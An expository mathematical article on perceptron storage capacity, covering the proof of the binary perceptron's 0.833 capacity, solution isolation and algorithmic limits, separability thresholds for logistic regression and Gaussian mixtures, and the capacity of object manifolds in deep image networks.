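Altschuler and Tikhomirov proved a much better upper bound of 0.847 in 2024, with a two-page argument that combines the cube with the Gardner volume V. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so rotating the cube at random does not change the average number of solutions. After the rotation, each corner is a uniformly random point on the sphere, so it is a solution with probability V. The cube has 2ᵈ corners, so the average number of solutions over rotations is 2ᵈV for a given dataset. Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved that V is typically close to e^(φd), so there are almost surely no solutions if φ is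 below −ln 2.

Gardner's formula gives φ as a minimum over q, so any value of q gives an upper bound. The choice q = 1/2 makes the integral easy. At κ = 0, the argument of H is then a standard normal variable, so H is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and its logarithm averages −1. The bound becomes

φ ≤ (1 − ln 2)/2 − α

The right-hand side is below −ln 2 when α exceeds (1 + ln 2)/2, which is about 0.8466. Krauth and Mézard used the same comparison in 1989 to estimate the capacity as 0.85, before anyone had proved the volume formula. The estimate is slightly too high because the shape of the solution set is not completely independent of the cube.

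### Proving the value 0.833

The standard way to prove that solutions exist is the second-moment method. If the average of the squared number of solutions is at most a constant times the square of the average number, then a solution exists with at least some fixed positive probability. For the binary perceptron, the method fails at every positive load because the average solution varies so much from dataset to dataset. Jian Ding and Nike Sun overcame this difficulty in work that first appeared in 2018 and was later published in a journal (Ding and Sun, 2025).

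The proof first uses approximate message passing, an algorithm that estimates the average solution for a given dataset. It then holds the algorithm's successive estimates fixed and counts only the solutions that have prescribed inner products with those estimates. This removes the variation in the average solution between datasets, so the second-moment method works for the restricted count. The other solutions can be ignored because a positive restricted count is enough to show that a solution exists.

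Their theorem shows that at every load below the predicted constant, a solution exists with a probability that stays above some positive number as d grows. The theorem depends on the numerical condition that an explicit function of one variable is negative everywhere except at two known points. This function describes how much pairs of solutions at each distance contribute to the second moment.

Changji Xu proved that the transition is sharp for inputs with ±1 coordinates, and Shuta Nakajima and Sun then proved it for a broad class of inputs. Each d has a threshold load, and once d is large enough, the probability that a solution exists drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within any fixed distance of that threshold. These theorems do not determine the threshold or show that it converges as d grows. Combined with Ding and Sun's theorem, which gives only a positive probability, they imply that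 solutions exist with probability tending to 1 at every load below the constant. Nakajima and Sun also showed that the threshold is asymptotically the same for Gaussian and ±1 inputs. This connects the proofs, which use Gaussian inputs, to Krauth and Mézard's model, which uses inputs with ±1 coordinates.

The matching upper bound was harder to prove because it has to account for every solution. Without the restriction on inner products, the number of variables in Ding and Sun's calculation grows with the number of steps of the algorithm. In 2024, Huang reduced the number of variables to two. In his artificial model, he chooses the average solution first and then draws inputs consistent with it. The consistency equations are linear in the inputs, so the inputs remain Gaussian and the average number of solutions is easy to calculate. Most of the proof shows that any event that is very unlikely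 in this model is also unlikely for ordinary random data. If an explicit function of two variables is never positive, then a solution is very unlikely to exist in the model at a load above the constant, and therefore unlikely to exist for ordinary random data.

By 2024, the conjecture therefore depended on two inequalities. Both were supported by plots and ordinary numerical calculations, which have rounding errors and check only selected points. In July 2026, Shmalo proved both in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*. The proof uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain it. If a function's computed interval over a small cell lies entirely below zero, the function is negative everywhere in that cell.

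Huang's function couldn't be checked directly because its domain is the whole plane and it approaches zero in some directions far from the origin. Shmalo changed coordinates so that the plane became a bounded convex region, then covered most of this region with 3,321 cells on which the function is provably negative. The function also equals zero at one point, where no interval calculation can establish a strict sign. Around that point, Shmalo bounded the function from above along each ray from the point. The bound has value and slope zero at the point and curves downward, so it can't become positive. Shmalo verified Ding and Sun's condition with a similar calculation in one variable, after replacing some constants in an early version of their paper that failed the interval check.

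At zero margin, the capacity of the binary perceptron has been proved to equal the constant that Krauth and Mézard predicted, which lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. At any other margin κ, Huang's upper bound still depends on numerical conditions for that κ.

According to the paper's declaration, two AI systems did most of the work. Anthropic's Fable 5 developed the main mathematical ideas, including the change of coordinates and the argument along rays, and wrote most of the proof code and the first manuscript. OpenAI's Codex re-audited the proof, repaired parts of the code, completed the final computations and assembled the files needed to reproduce them. Shmalo set the goal, and the systems chose their own approaches in long unattended sessions. He supervised the runs, reviewed the mathematics and takes responsibility for the paper. Separate checks caught two mistakes, a faulty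 error estimate and a wrong sign. Interval arithmetic could not have caught either, because it guarantees only that the computer evaluates a formula correctly.

One of the recent general formulas for ln Z that Chen and Mourrat cite is for binary weights. OpenAI obtained it in September 2026. It replaces the two numbers q and r with two increasing functions, which allow for a hierarchy of overlaps. In *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron*, Franchini, Concetti and Bardella (2026) reach the same expression by adding weights and examples to the system. With a single overlap and a strict margin, this expression reduces to the formula that Krauth and Mézard used.

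### Isolated solutions

For the spherical perceptron, linear programming finds a solution whenever one exists. No comparable method is known for binary weights. Checking all 2ᵈ weight vectors always works, but it would take far too long even for d = 100. Another approach is to start from a weight vector and flip a few weights at a time, keeping changes that reduce the number of errors, but the arrangement of the solutions makes this difficult.

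Krauth and Mézard's result suggested that solutions are far apart, since each group of copies contained a single weight vector. In 2013 the physicists Haiping Huang, Michael Wong and Yoshiyuki Kabashima calculated that a typical solution has no other solution within a distance proportional to d. Gong and Li (2026) proved this in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* for every positive load and every margin. They showed that, for some fixed fraction δ, all but a vanishing share of the solutions differ from every other solution in more than δd weights.

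The reason is that a typical solution classifies many examples only barely correctly. If d = 10,000 and the load is 0.5, flipping any one weight of a typical solution misclassifies about 40 of the 5,000 examples on average. The probability that a flip misclassifies none is around e^(−40), so almost certainly none of the 10,000 possible flips leaves every example correctly classified. Flipping k weights changes each weighted sum by an amount proportional to √k, so the probability that all examples stay correctly classified is about e^(−c√(dk)) for some constant c. If k is a small enough fraction of d, the number of ways to choose the k weights grows more slowly than the inverse of this probability.

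Proving this estimate took decades because the analysis is simplest for datasets with a planted solution, and these differ detectably from ordinary datasets. To plant a solution, one chooses the weight vector first and then draws only examples that it classifies correctly, so the signed examples lean toward that vector. Gong and Li avoid comparing the two kinds of dataset by using the fact that adding an example can remove solutions but not create them.

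Will Perkins and Xu, and independently Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly, had earlier proved that typical solutions of the symmetric binary perceptron are isolated at every load below capacity. This problem requires |w·x|/√d ≤ κ for every example. If w is a solution, so is −w, so the average solution is always zero. This makes planted and ordinary datasets similar enough for the simple estimate to carry over, which both proofs use.

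### Rare clusters and the limit of known algorithms

In *Binary perceptron computational gap*, Stojnic (2025) reports that the best efficient algorithms reach loads of about 0.75 to 0.77, although one would expect them to fail at every load if all solutions were isolated. With d = 10,000, they can fit about 7,500 to 7,700 random examples, while solutions exist for up to about 8,330.

The proposed explanation is that these algorithms find atypical solutions. Nearly all solutions are isolated, but there are exponentially many solutions, so even a tiny fraction of them can be a large number. A series of studies beginning in 2015 looked for weight vectors with as many solutions as possible nearby and found dense clusters of solutions. Within a cluster, small changes to the weights lead from one solution to another, and a search can approach the cluster from many directions. This explanation is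 consistent with Gong and Li's theorem, which implies that only an exponentially small fraction of solutions have exponentially many others within distance δd, so a solution drawn at random would almost never belong to a dense cluster.

Calculations cited by Stojnic indicate that the clusters break up at loads between 0.77 and 0.78, about where the best algorithms stop finding solutions. This agreement is the main evidence that the clusters explain the algorithms' success, but it is not proof. The evidence that such clusters exist is firmer in the symmetric model. Abbe, Li and Sly proved that, at low enough loads, some of its solutions form a connected cluster extending across the whole cube, even though typical solutions are isolated. In this model, clusters whose width is proportional to d exist at every load below capacity.

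The symmetric model also provides evidence that solutions can exist at loads where they are hard to find. At loads well below its capacity, no two solutions have an overlap within a certain range, or a similar restriction holds for larger groups of solutions. If an algorithm's output changes only gradually as one dataset gradually replaces another, its successive solutions would have to pass through the forbidden overlaps, so the algorithm must fail somewhere along the way. Such algorithms also have trouble finding isolated solutions. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) reports this result for methods whose output is insensitive to small changes in the data.

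These results rule out only particular classes of algorithms. Finding a shortest path in a random network is easy even though its solutions have such an overlap gap, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Fitting binary weights is NP-hard, but that result concerns the worst datasets, so it doesn't show that random ones are hard to fit. Nobody has proved that efficient algorithms for the binary perceptron must stop below 0.833.

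Stojnic estimates where efficient algorithms stop finding solutions by repeating the Gaussian comparison at several levels, as he did for negative margins. The second level gives the capacity, 0.8331. The estimate falls at higher levels, reaching 0.7764 at the fifth, where successive levels differ by only about 0.001. From the third level on, a sequence of parameters that had been decreasing no longer decreases. Stojnic interprets this change as a sign that the calculation now describes where efficient algorithms can find solutions, rather than where solutions exist. As support, he cites a related model of memory in which practical algorithms come close to the corresponding higher-level estimate. The interpretation remains a conjecture, though 0.7764 falls within the range where the dense clusters break up. If it is correct, existing algorithms are already close to the limit for efficient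 algorithms, which cannot reach about the last 7% of the binary perceptron's capacity.

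## Labels that depend on the inputs

The capacities of 2 for the spherical perceptron and 0.833 for the binary perceptron apply when each label is a fair coin toss, independent of the input. Real labels usually depend on the inputs. In the extreme case, each label is exactly the sign of w*·x for some fixed weight vector w*. Then w* fits any number of examples, so every dataset is separable and the capacity is infinite.

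Most real problems lie between these two cases. A patient's measurements may indicate a higher probability of disease without determining whether the patient has it. For such problems, a specific model of the noise gives an exact threshold.

### When logistic regression has a best fit

Logistic regression assumes that an input x has the label +1 with probability σ(β₀ + β·x), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The sum β₀ + β·x is the logarithm of the odds of +1 against −1. Statisticians usually estimate β₀ and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable.

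These values do not always exist. Suppose a classifier with one weight b and no bias has two examples in one dimension, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The probability of both labels is σ(b)², which is 0.53 for b = 1 and 0.99 for b = 5. It keeps rising toward 1 as b grows but never reaches it, so no finite b is best. If we add a third example, x = 0.5 with label −1, no b can fit all three. A large b makes the third label very improbable, so the best value is now finite, b ≈ 1.57.

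In any dimension, separable data likewise have no finite best fit. If every choice of weights misclassifies at least one example, the likelihood eventually falls in every direction, so it has a maximum at some finite point. The maximum likelihood estimate also does not exist in the borderline case, where a hyperplane classifies some examples correctly and all the others lie exactly on it. This case has probability zero when the inputs have a continuous distribution, so the estimate exists exactly when the data are not separable, and the capacity is the load above which it exists.

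### The threshold for noisy labels

Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found this load for Gaussian inputs whose labels follow the logistic model. The covariance of the inputs does not matter, because an invertible linear map turns separating hyperplanes into separating hyperplanes. The threshold depends only on β₀ and on the strength of the signal γ, the standard deviation of β·x. It is

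d/n = h, where h = min over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀Y + t₁V − Z)₊²]

The capacity is 1/h. The variables have the following meanings.

- X is a standard normal variable, the input's component along β, rescaled to variance 1.
- Y is the label, which is +1 with probability σ(β₀ + γX) and −1 otherwise.
- V is the product YX, which tends to be positive when the signal is strong.
- Z is another standard normal variable, independent of the rest.
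- t₀ and t₁ are ordinary numbers, and a₊ again means a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

The proof uses a random subspace and a cone. After a rotation, the labels depend only on the first coordinate of the inputs, and the other d − 1 coordinates are pure noise. If weights b₀, b₁, …, b_d fit the data, the n numbers yᵢ(b₀ + b·xᵢ) are all positive. The list of these numbers is a weighted sum of the labels **Y**, the list **V** of products yᵢxᵢ₁, and d − 1 lists of noise multiplied by the labels. This multiplication leaves the noise standard normal, so the noise lists span a subspace with a uniformly random orientation.

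The data are separable if some combination of the noise lists, **Y** and **V** has no negative entry. Apart from exponentially rare exceptions, this happens when the noise subspace contains a nonzero list of the form t₀**Y** + t₁**V** + **u**, where **u** has no negative entries. All lists of this form make up a cone. By the rule for statistical dimension, the subspace and the cone share a nonzero list when d − 1 plus the cone's statistical dimension exceeds n.

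The statistical dimension is n minus the average squared distance from a Gaussian list **Z** to the cone. For given t₀ and t₁, the best **u** makes up the difference wherever **Z** is larger than t₀**Y** + t₁**V**. Only the entries where **Z** is smaller contribute to the squared distance, which is the sum of (t₀yᵢ + t₁vᵢ − zᵢ)₊². Minimizing over t₀ and t₁ gives about nh. The subspace therefore meets the cone when d + n − nh > n, or d/n > h.

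When there is no signal and both labels are equally common, t₀Y + t₁V − Z is symmetric around zero. Its positive half therefore contributes half of the mean square, (t₀² + t₁² + 1)/2, which is smallest at t₀ = t₁ = 0. So h is 1/2 and n/d is 2, as in Cover's count. With a signal, V is more often positive than negative, so a negative t₁ makes the sum mostly negative, which lowers h and raises the capacity. For β₀ = 0, the formula gives these values.

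| Signal strength γ | Labels that the true hyperplane gets right | Capacity n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.28 |
| 2 | 78% | 2.90 |
| 4 | 87% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 95% | 10.1 |

A moderate signal raises the capacity surprisingly little. At γ = 2, a hyperplane can predict 78% of all labels, yet the capacity is less than one and a half times that for labels chosen by coin toss. A perfect fit must also match the 22% of labels that this hyperplane gets wrong.

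### Simulations and later theorems

Candès and Sur tested the formula on simulated datasets of 4,000 examples, with up to 2,400 dimensions and signal strengths from 0 to 10. For each combination of dimension and signal strength, they generated 50 datasets and used linear programming to check whether a hyperplane could separate the two classes in each. The boundary between separable and non-separable datasets closely followed the predicted curve.

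They also simulated labels that are +1 with a fixed probability, regardless of the inputs. When both labels were equally likely, the estimate existed in every run with fewer than 2,000 dimensions. With 90% of the labels +1, it existed in every run below 960 dimensions and in none above 1,120. The theoretical threshold is 1,020. As n grows, the range of d/n over which the transition occurs narrows like 1/√n, as in Cover's formula.

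Their theorem covers only the logistic model and Gaussian inputs. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends it to many other models with two possible outcomes, and to elliptical inputs, which include Gaussian inputs multiplied by random lengths. *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models* (Koriyama and Bellec, 2025) derives the threshold for responses that depend on one weighted sum of the inputs through an unknown function.

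When n and d are comparable, the maximum likelihood estimate is biased even if it exists. Sur and Candès had developed corrections based on a system of equations, but, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out, these do not apply where the data are separable. On the other side of the threshold, researchers had assumed that the equations have a solution, but for logistic regression they had proved this only for the case without a signal. Koriyama and Bellec also proved that a solution exists exactly when n/d is above the threshold.

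### Two clusters with different centers

Logistic regression starts from the inputs and draws the labels. One can also draw the label first, then draw the input from that label's cluster. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) uses two clusters with centers μ and −μ, where μ has length about 1, and adds Gaussian noise of variance Δ to every coordinate. Let m = 1/√Δ be the distance from each center to the midpoint, in standard deviations of the noise.

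Even someone who knows both centers misclassifies some points, because the clusters overlap along the line that joins them. Mignacco and colleagues prove a formula for the separability threshold by Gordon's inequality. It is equivalent to Candès and Sur's minimization with a different V, which is now a normal variable with mean m and variance 1. For clusters of equal size, it becomes

α_c = max over r of (1 − r²)/E[(Z − rm)₊²]

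Here r, between 0 and 1, is the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and μ. Turning the weight vector toward μ moves the examples away from the boundary on their correct sides, which shrinks the denominator. It also leaves less of the vector for fitting the noise in the other directions, which shrinks the numerator. The value of r that best balances these two effects determines the capacity.

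| Distance m from center to midpoint | Errors of a classifier that knows the centers | Capacity n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 2.34 |
| 1 | 16% | 3.70 |
| 2 | 2.3% | about 21 |

Doubling the distance from 1 to 2 raises the capacity more than fivefold. In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate about 3,700 examples at distance 1 and almost 21,000 at distance 2.

The clusters need not be Gaussian. In *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2023) give each point its own random noise variance, which can produce heavy tails and even infinite variance. They derive the threshold by the replica method, and it approaches Cover's value as the clusters become infinitely wide. The capacity depends on how the variance is distributed across points as well as on its average. If half of the points have variance 0.5 and the rest 1.5,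 the capacity is about 4.03, compared with 3.70 when every point has variance 1. With random labels and a positive margin, the same kind of variation in the points' lengths lowered the capacity.

For more than two clusters, the classifier has one weight vector per class and chooses the class with the largest weighted sum. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) prove equations for any fixed number of classes and solve them numerically. With randomly placed centers, the threshold rises with the number of classes and falls as the noise grows. They attribute the rise with the number of classes to each cluster having fewer points at a given load. Simulations with 1,000 dimensions and two to five classes agreed with the equations. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, Barnfield, Cui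 and Lu (2025) quantify capacity for sequences in which only a few tokens carry the signal.

### Examples that resemble each other

In all these models the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and a relation between labels and inputs can only raise the capacity. Such a relation can lower the capacity if the examples depend on each other. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* considers Gaussian inputs that resemble one another and finds a capacity below 2 when similar inputs get different labels. In the most extreme case the capacity is zero, because the classifier cannot fit even the first two examples. The paper followed reports that a perceptron seemed to store fewer than two patterns per weight when patterns and labels came from a single sequence of bits.

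### Uneven labels and stored information

The capacity can exceed 2 even if individual labels are unrelated to their inputs. As in Gardner's model of memory with uneven states, it is enough that one label is more common than the other and that the classifier has a bias or something that acts as one. According to *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns*, uneven inputs alone do not change the capacity. If both inputs and labels are uneven, the capacity depends only on how uneven the labels are.

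When the labels are independent of the inputs, Candès and Sur's formula reduces to the minimum of E[(tY − Z)₊²] over t. For 75% positive labels, it gives the same capacity as Gardner's formula, 2.41. Each label carries less information when the labels are unbalanced, because guessing the more common label is right more than half the time. If a fraction p of the labels are +1, the information per label is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

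| Share of +1 labels | Capacity n/d | Bits per label | Bits stored per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.41 | 0.81 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 3.91 | 0.47 | 1.84 |
| 99% | 19.2 | 0.08 | 1.55 |

A network of 10,000 neurons could store about 39,000 patterns in which 90% of the states are +1, compared with 20,000 balanced patterns. The larger set would still contain about 8% less information.

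The number of patterns rises because the bias can put the typical input s standard deviations inside the + side, which makes nearly all positive examples correct without adjusting the weights. The weights then have to move each negative example across that distance. In the formula, a negative example contributes about 1 + s² and a positive one almost nothing. If only a small fraction ε of the labels are negative, the best s² is about 2 ln(1/ε), and the capacity is about 1/(2ε ln(1/ε)). Each label carries about ε log₂(1/ε) bits on average, so the capacity times the information per label slowly approaches 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits per weight, as ε goes to zero. This limit is finite and nonzero because the information in a negative label and the difficulty of fitting it both grow in proportion to ln(1/ε).

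The number of patterns is a poor measure of stored information in other models too. *Optimal Capacity of the Blume-Emery-Griffiths perceptron* therefore calculates the information separately from the capacity, which it finds to be 2.24 for a perceptron with three-state neurons.

### Capacity and errors on new data

A high capacity does not guarantee accurate predictions. When a noiseless rule generates the labels, the capacity is infinite, but a classifier trained on only a few examples predicts hardly better than chance. The test error, the fraction of new examples that a trained classifier gets wrong, must therefore be calculated separately.

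The test errors of different learning rules can be compared exactly in the model of two equal clusters. If r is the cosine of the angle between the learned weight vector and the line joining the centers, the test error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds rm. Below capacity, many hyperplanes fit the data. Minimizing the logistic loss with a vanishing penalty on the size of the weights leads to the one with the largest margin, as Mignacco and colleagues illustrate. The following table compares the test error of this hyperplane, for m = 1, with that of Hopfield's rule, which averages the signed examples.

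| Load n/d | Test error with the largest margin | Test error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 28% | 21% |
| 3.70 (capacity) | 27% | 19% |

Mignacco and colleagues show that no method classifies new examples better than the average in this model. At a load of 2, however, the average misclassifies about 11% of the training examples, even though some hyperplanes fit them all. To fit the examples that noise has put on the wrong side, a hyperplane has to tilt, which turns its normal away from the line between the centers.

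The test error of logistic regression has only a kink at the capacity of 3.70, where the training error stops being zero. Least squares fits the labels +1 and −1 as if they were measurements. Without a penalty, its test error peaks at a load of 1, where the number of equations equals the number of weights, and approaches 50% there. By a load of 3.70 it has fallen to about 22%, below the error of the hyperplane with the largest margin.

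In other models, the test error does peak near the separability threshold. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) studies a classifier on logistic data as it gains features, which capture more of the signal and lower the load. The test error can fall, rise around the threshold, and fall again once the data are separable, a pattern called double descent. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) derives the exact limiting error and finds that the shape of the curve depends on the covariance of the inputs and on how the signal aligns with it. For a classifier that uses fixed random features, the error is lowest when there are far more features than a perfect fit requires.

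A penalty on large weights removes both the kink and the peak. For two clusters of equal size, Mignacco and colleagues find that the test error keeps falling as the penalty grows, until it reaches the best possible value. If one cluster contains 20% of the examples, an intermediate penalty gives the lowest test error, which is still slightly above the best possible value. If the penalty is too strong, the classifier assigns every point to the larger cluster.

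Loureiro and colleagues tested whether such formulas hold for real images. They trained logistic regression with a penalty on two collections, each containing 70,000 images of 784 pixels, to tell even from odd handwritten digits in one and clothes from accessories in the other. Their equations predicted the test error well over a range of training set sizes, using only the mean and covariance of each class. The classifier's errors in these tasks depended on little more than those two statistics, even though images of clothes are not Gaussian clusters.

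## Separating manifolds instead of points

Photographs of a dog from different angles give different input vectors, but a classifier that recognizes the dog must give them all the same label. These vectors form a cloud in the input space, or a continuous surface if the angle varies smoothly. Chung and other neuroscientists call such a set an object manifold. If each of n manifolds gets one random label for all its points, the load n/d and the capacity are measured in manifolds per dimension instead of points per dimension.

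A manifold can contain infinitely many points, yet the capacity is still positive. If a manifold shrinks to a point, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, the manifold extends without limit in D directions. A hyperplane then cuts it somewhere unless the weight vector is perpendicular to all D directions. With n such manifolds, this imposes nD conditions and leaves the weight vector d − nD dimensions. In the remaining dimensions each manifold looks like a single point, so by Cover's count a hyperplane can separate them if n is less than 2(d − nD). The capacity is therefore

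α_c = 1/(D + ½)

For D = 10, this is about 0.095. In 1,000 dimensions, 95 manifolds take up 950 directions, and the other 50 are enough to separate up to 100 points.

### One condition for every point

All other D-dimensional manifolds fall between these extremes. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) calculated the capacity for such manifolds by Gardner's method. In their model, the manifolds have the same shape but random positions and orientations, and D stays fixed as n and d grow. The Gardner volume is the fraction of weight vectors that classify every point of every manifold correctly with a margin of at least κ. Each point still excludes the weights on one side of a hyperplane, so the argument that the solutions cannot form separate clusters still applies.

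The replica calculation reduces the problem to a single manifold:

1/α_c(κ) = average over T of F(T), where F(T) = min ‖V − T‖² subject to V·S ≥ κ for every S

Here S lists a point's D + 1 coordinates, one along the direction of the manifold's center and D along its own axes. T consists of D + 1 independent standard normal variables and describes how the weight vector would lie relative to the manifold if only the other manifolds determined it. V describes the same relation once this manifold is also taken into account. F is zero if T already puts the whole manifold on the correct side. Otherwise, F is the squared length of the smallest change to T that does so. For a single point, F is (κ − t)² whenever t is below κ, which gives Gardner's α_c(κ). Clark and Sompolinsky derived the same manifold formula by their cavity method.

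At zero margin, the average of F is the statistical dimension of the cone formed by all rays from the origin through the manifold's convex hull. A point gives a single ray, with statistical dimension ½. A D-dimensional manifold of unlimited extent gives half of a (D + 1)-dimensional space, with statistical dimension D + ½. This average equals 1/α_c, and a hyperplane can separate the manifolds as long as their statistical dimensions add up to less than d. For Gaussian positions and axes, the rule for random subspaces and cones gives this result without replicas. If the manifolds have different shapes, 1/α_c is the average of their statistical dimensions.

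An algorithm can also find the hyperplane despite the infinitely many conditions. Chung and colleagues use a cutting-plane method, which starts with a few points from each manifold, finds the best hyperplane for them, adds points where that hyperplane violates the conditions, and repeats.

### The capacity for balls

Suppose each manifold is a D-dimensional ball whose radius is R times the distance from the origin to its center. Let t be the length of a D-dimensional standard Gaussian vector and t₀ another standard normal variable. At zero margin, 1/α_c is the average of a quantity with three cases:

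- 0 if t₀ ≥ Rt, when the whole ball is already on the correct side,
- (Rt − t₀)²/(1 + R²) if −t/R < t₀ < Rt, when the ball touches the hyperplane at one point,
- t² + t₀² if t₀ ≤ −t/R, when the whole ball has to lie in the hyperplane.

For D = 10, the formula gives the following values.

| Radius R | Dimensions used per ball | Capacity n/d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
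| 1 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 0.098 |
| Unlimited | 10.5 | 0.095 |

Even a ball with a tenth of the center's distance as its radius lowers the capacity by more than a third. The weight vector has a random component along each of the ball's D axes, and together these components have a length of about √D. The ball therefore reaches about R√D toward the hyperplane, and its center needs that much extra margin. When D is large, the capacity is approximately

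α_c((κ + R√D)/√(1 + R²))

where the function α_c is Gardner's capacity for points. With D = 100 and R = 0.1, the balls act like points with a margin of about 1, so the capacity is about 0.52. High-dimensional manifolds therefore have a substantial capacity only if their radius is no larger than about 1/√D.

### Anchor points, radius and dimension

Chung and colleagues use the hyperplane with the largest margin to determine the radius and dimension of real manifolds, which are not balls. The hyperplane's weight vector is a weighted sum of at most one point from each manifold's convex hull, called the manifold's anchor point. Replacing every manifold with its anchor point would give the same hyperplane. The anchor point may be a corner of the manifold, a point on an edge or face, or an interior point if the whole manifold lies in the margin plane. It depends on the labels and positions of the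 other manifolds, so each manifold has a distribution of anchor points.

Let s be the displacement of the anchor point from the manifold's center, divided by the center's distance from the origin, and let **t** be the part of T that belongs to the manifold's D axes. The effective radius and dimension are

R_M² = average of ‖s‖², D_M = average of (**t**·s/‖s‖)²

The radius R_M measures how far the anchor points lie from the center, and the dimension D_M measures how many directions they spread over. If D_M is at least about 5, the capacity is close to that of balls with this radius and dimension. For manifolds too large for the small-radius case, the capacity is about (1 + 1/R_M²)/D_M.

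A manifold's effective dimension can be much smaller than the number of directions in which it extends. A small polytope with 200 corners, two on each of 100 equal axes, has an effective dimension of about 2 ln 100, or 9. Chung and colleagues fitted an ellipsoid to one class of images in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. The ellipsoid extended in 1,023 directions, but its effective dimension was about 15 when they scaled it down.

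### Counting labelings of structured inputs

Chung and colleagues knew of no general extension of Cover's theorem to manifolds. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019), in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data*, developed one for manifolds that consist of a few points. The simplest is a pair of points with a fixed angle between them, both of which must get the same label. Let Ψ be the probability that a random hyperplane through the origin leaves both points on the same side, which is 1 minus the angle divided by 180°. Averaged over the positions of the pairs, the number of separable labelings satisfies

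C(n+1, d) = ΨC(n, d) + C(n, d−1) + (1 − Ψ)C(n, d−2)

If the two points coincide, Ψ is 1 and the recursion reduces to Cover's. For large d, the capacity is 2/(3 − 2Ψ) pairs per dimension, which is 1.2 for pairs at 60° and 1 for pairs at right angles. Lopez, Schröder and Opper derived the same formula with replicas in 1995, and it also follows from the statistical dimension of the cone through two points. Rotondo and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on random pairs, and even in five dimensions the measured capacity was within about 1% of the formula.

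The counting and replica calculations no longer agree exactly for triangles. The counting recursion depends on the order in which the three points are added, so Rotondo and colleagues average over the possible orders. For triangles whose corners are 60° apart, their counting formula gives 0.923 and the cone formula gives 0.919, a difference too small to notice in their simulations. But as the plane of an equilateral triangle approaches the origin, counting gives 0.46 and the cone formula gives 0.40. Counting also has not reproduced Gardner's capacity with a margin, which would require manifolds with infinitely many points.

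*Beyond the storage capacity* (2020) shows that, for structured data, the number of separable labelings first rises and then falls toward zero as examples are added. The capacity does not reveal this fall, which never happens with single points. In three dimensions with pairs at right angles, the recursion gives an average of 4 separable labelings for three pairs but only 0.37 for ten, whereas ten single points would have 92. With enough pairs, nearly every hyperplane splits at least one of them, so usually no labeling is separable.

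### Capacity across the layers of image networks

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues made the first extensive measurements on trained networks. They used AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each manifold consisted of one layer's responses to the images of one class, and they used 50 classes and 4,096 randomly chosen neurons per layer.

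If each manifold consists of M random points, the capacity is 2/M, because a hyperplane must classify nM unrelated points. At the pixel layer, the capacity was about this low, so the images of one class were hardly easier to keep on the same side of a hyperplane than random images. In the last layers, the capacity was about ten times as high. The following values are for AlexNet and the 10% of each class's images that it classified most confidently. The last column applies the formula for large manifolds.

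| Layer | Effective dimension | Effective radius | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | above 80 | above 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Last feature layer | about 20 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

Two controls indicate that training caused most of the change. A network with the same layers but random weights showed very little improvement, and randomly reassigning the images to classes removed the improvement in the trained network. To separate the effects of dimension and radius, Cohen and colleagues calculated the capacity of balls with each layer's dimension but the pixel layer's radius. These balls reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones, so the falling dimension was the main cause of the improvement.

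They also made smooth manifolds by shifting or shearing single images, using 64 images for distortions with two parameters. For the largest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer. In all three networks, most of the increase came in the last layers.

The theory assumes that the manifolds' centers are uncorrelated, which is false for real images. Cohen and colleagues therefore removed the directions that many centers shared before applying the theory. To test the result, they projected the responses onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until only half of the random labelings were separable. The measured capacities agreed well with the theory and depended little on the number of objects once there were about 50.

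### Measuring how representations form

Later work made this projection test the definition of capacity. The test gives the n manifolds in a dataset random labels and projects them onto random subspaces. Capacity is n divided by the critical dimension, which is roughly the number of dimensions at which the manifolds become separable. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that amounts to the average statistical dimension of the cone through all the signed manifolds. The formula uses the manifolds' actual positions, so it does not require uncorrelated centers. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites the crude approximations in earlier applications as the motivation for this approach.

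Chou and colleagues used capacity to study whether a network learns new features or mostly adjusts its readout. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and varied a scale factor that controls how fast the intermediate layers learn relative to the readout. Test accuracy rose whether or not the features changed much, but the increase in capacity tracked the scale factor, so capacity could be used to distinguish the two kinds of learning when accuracy alone could not.

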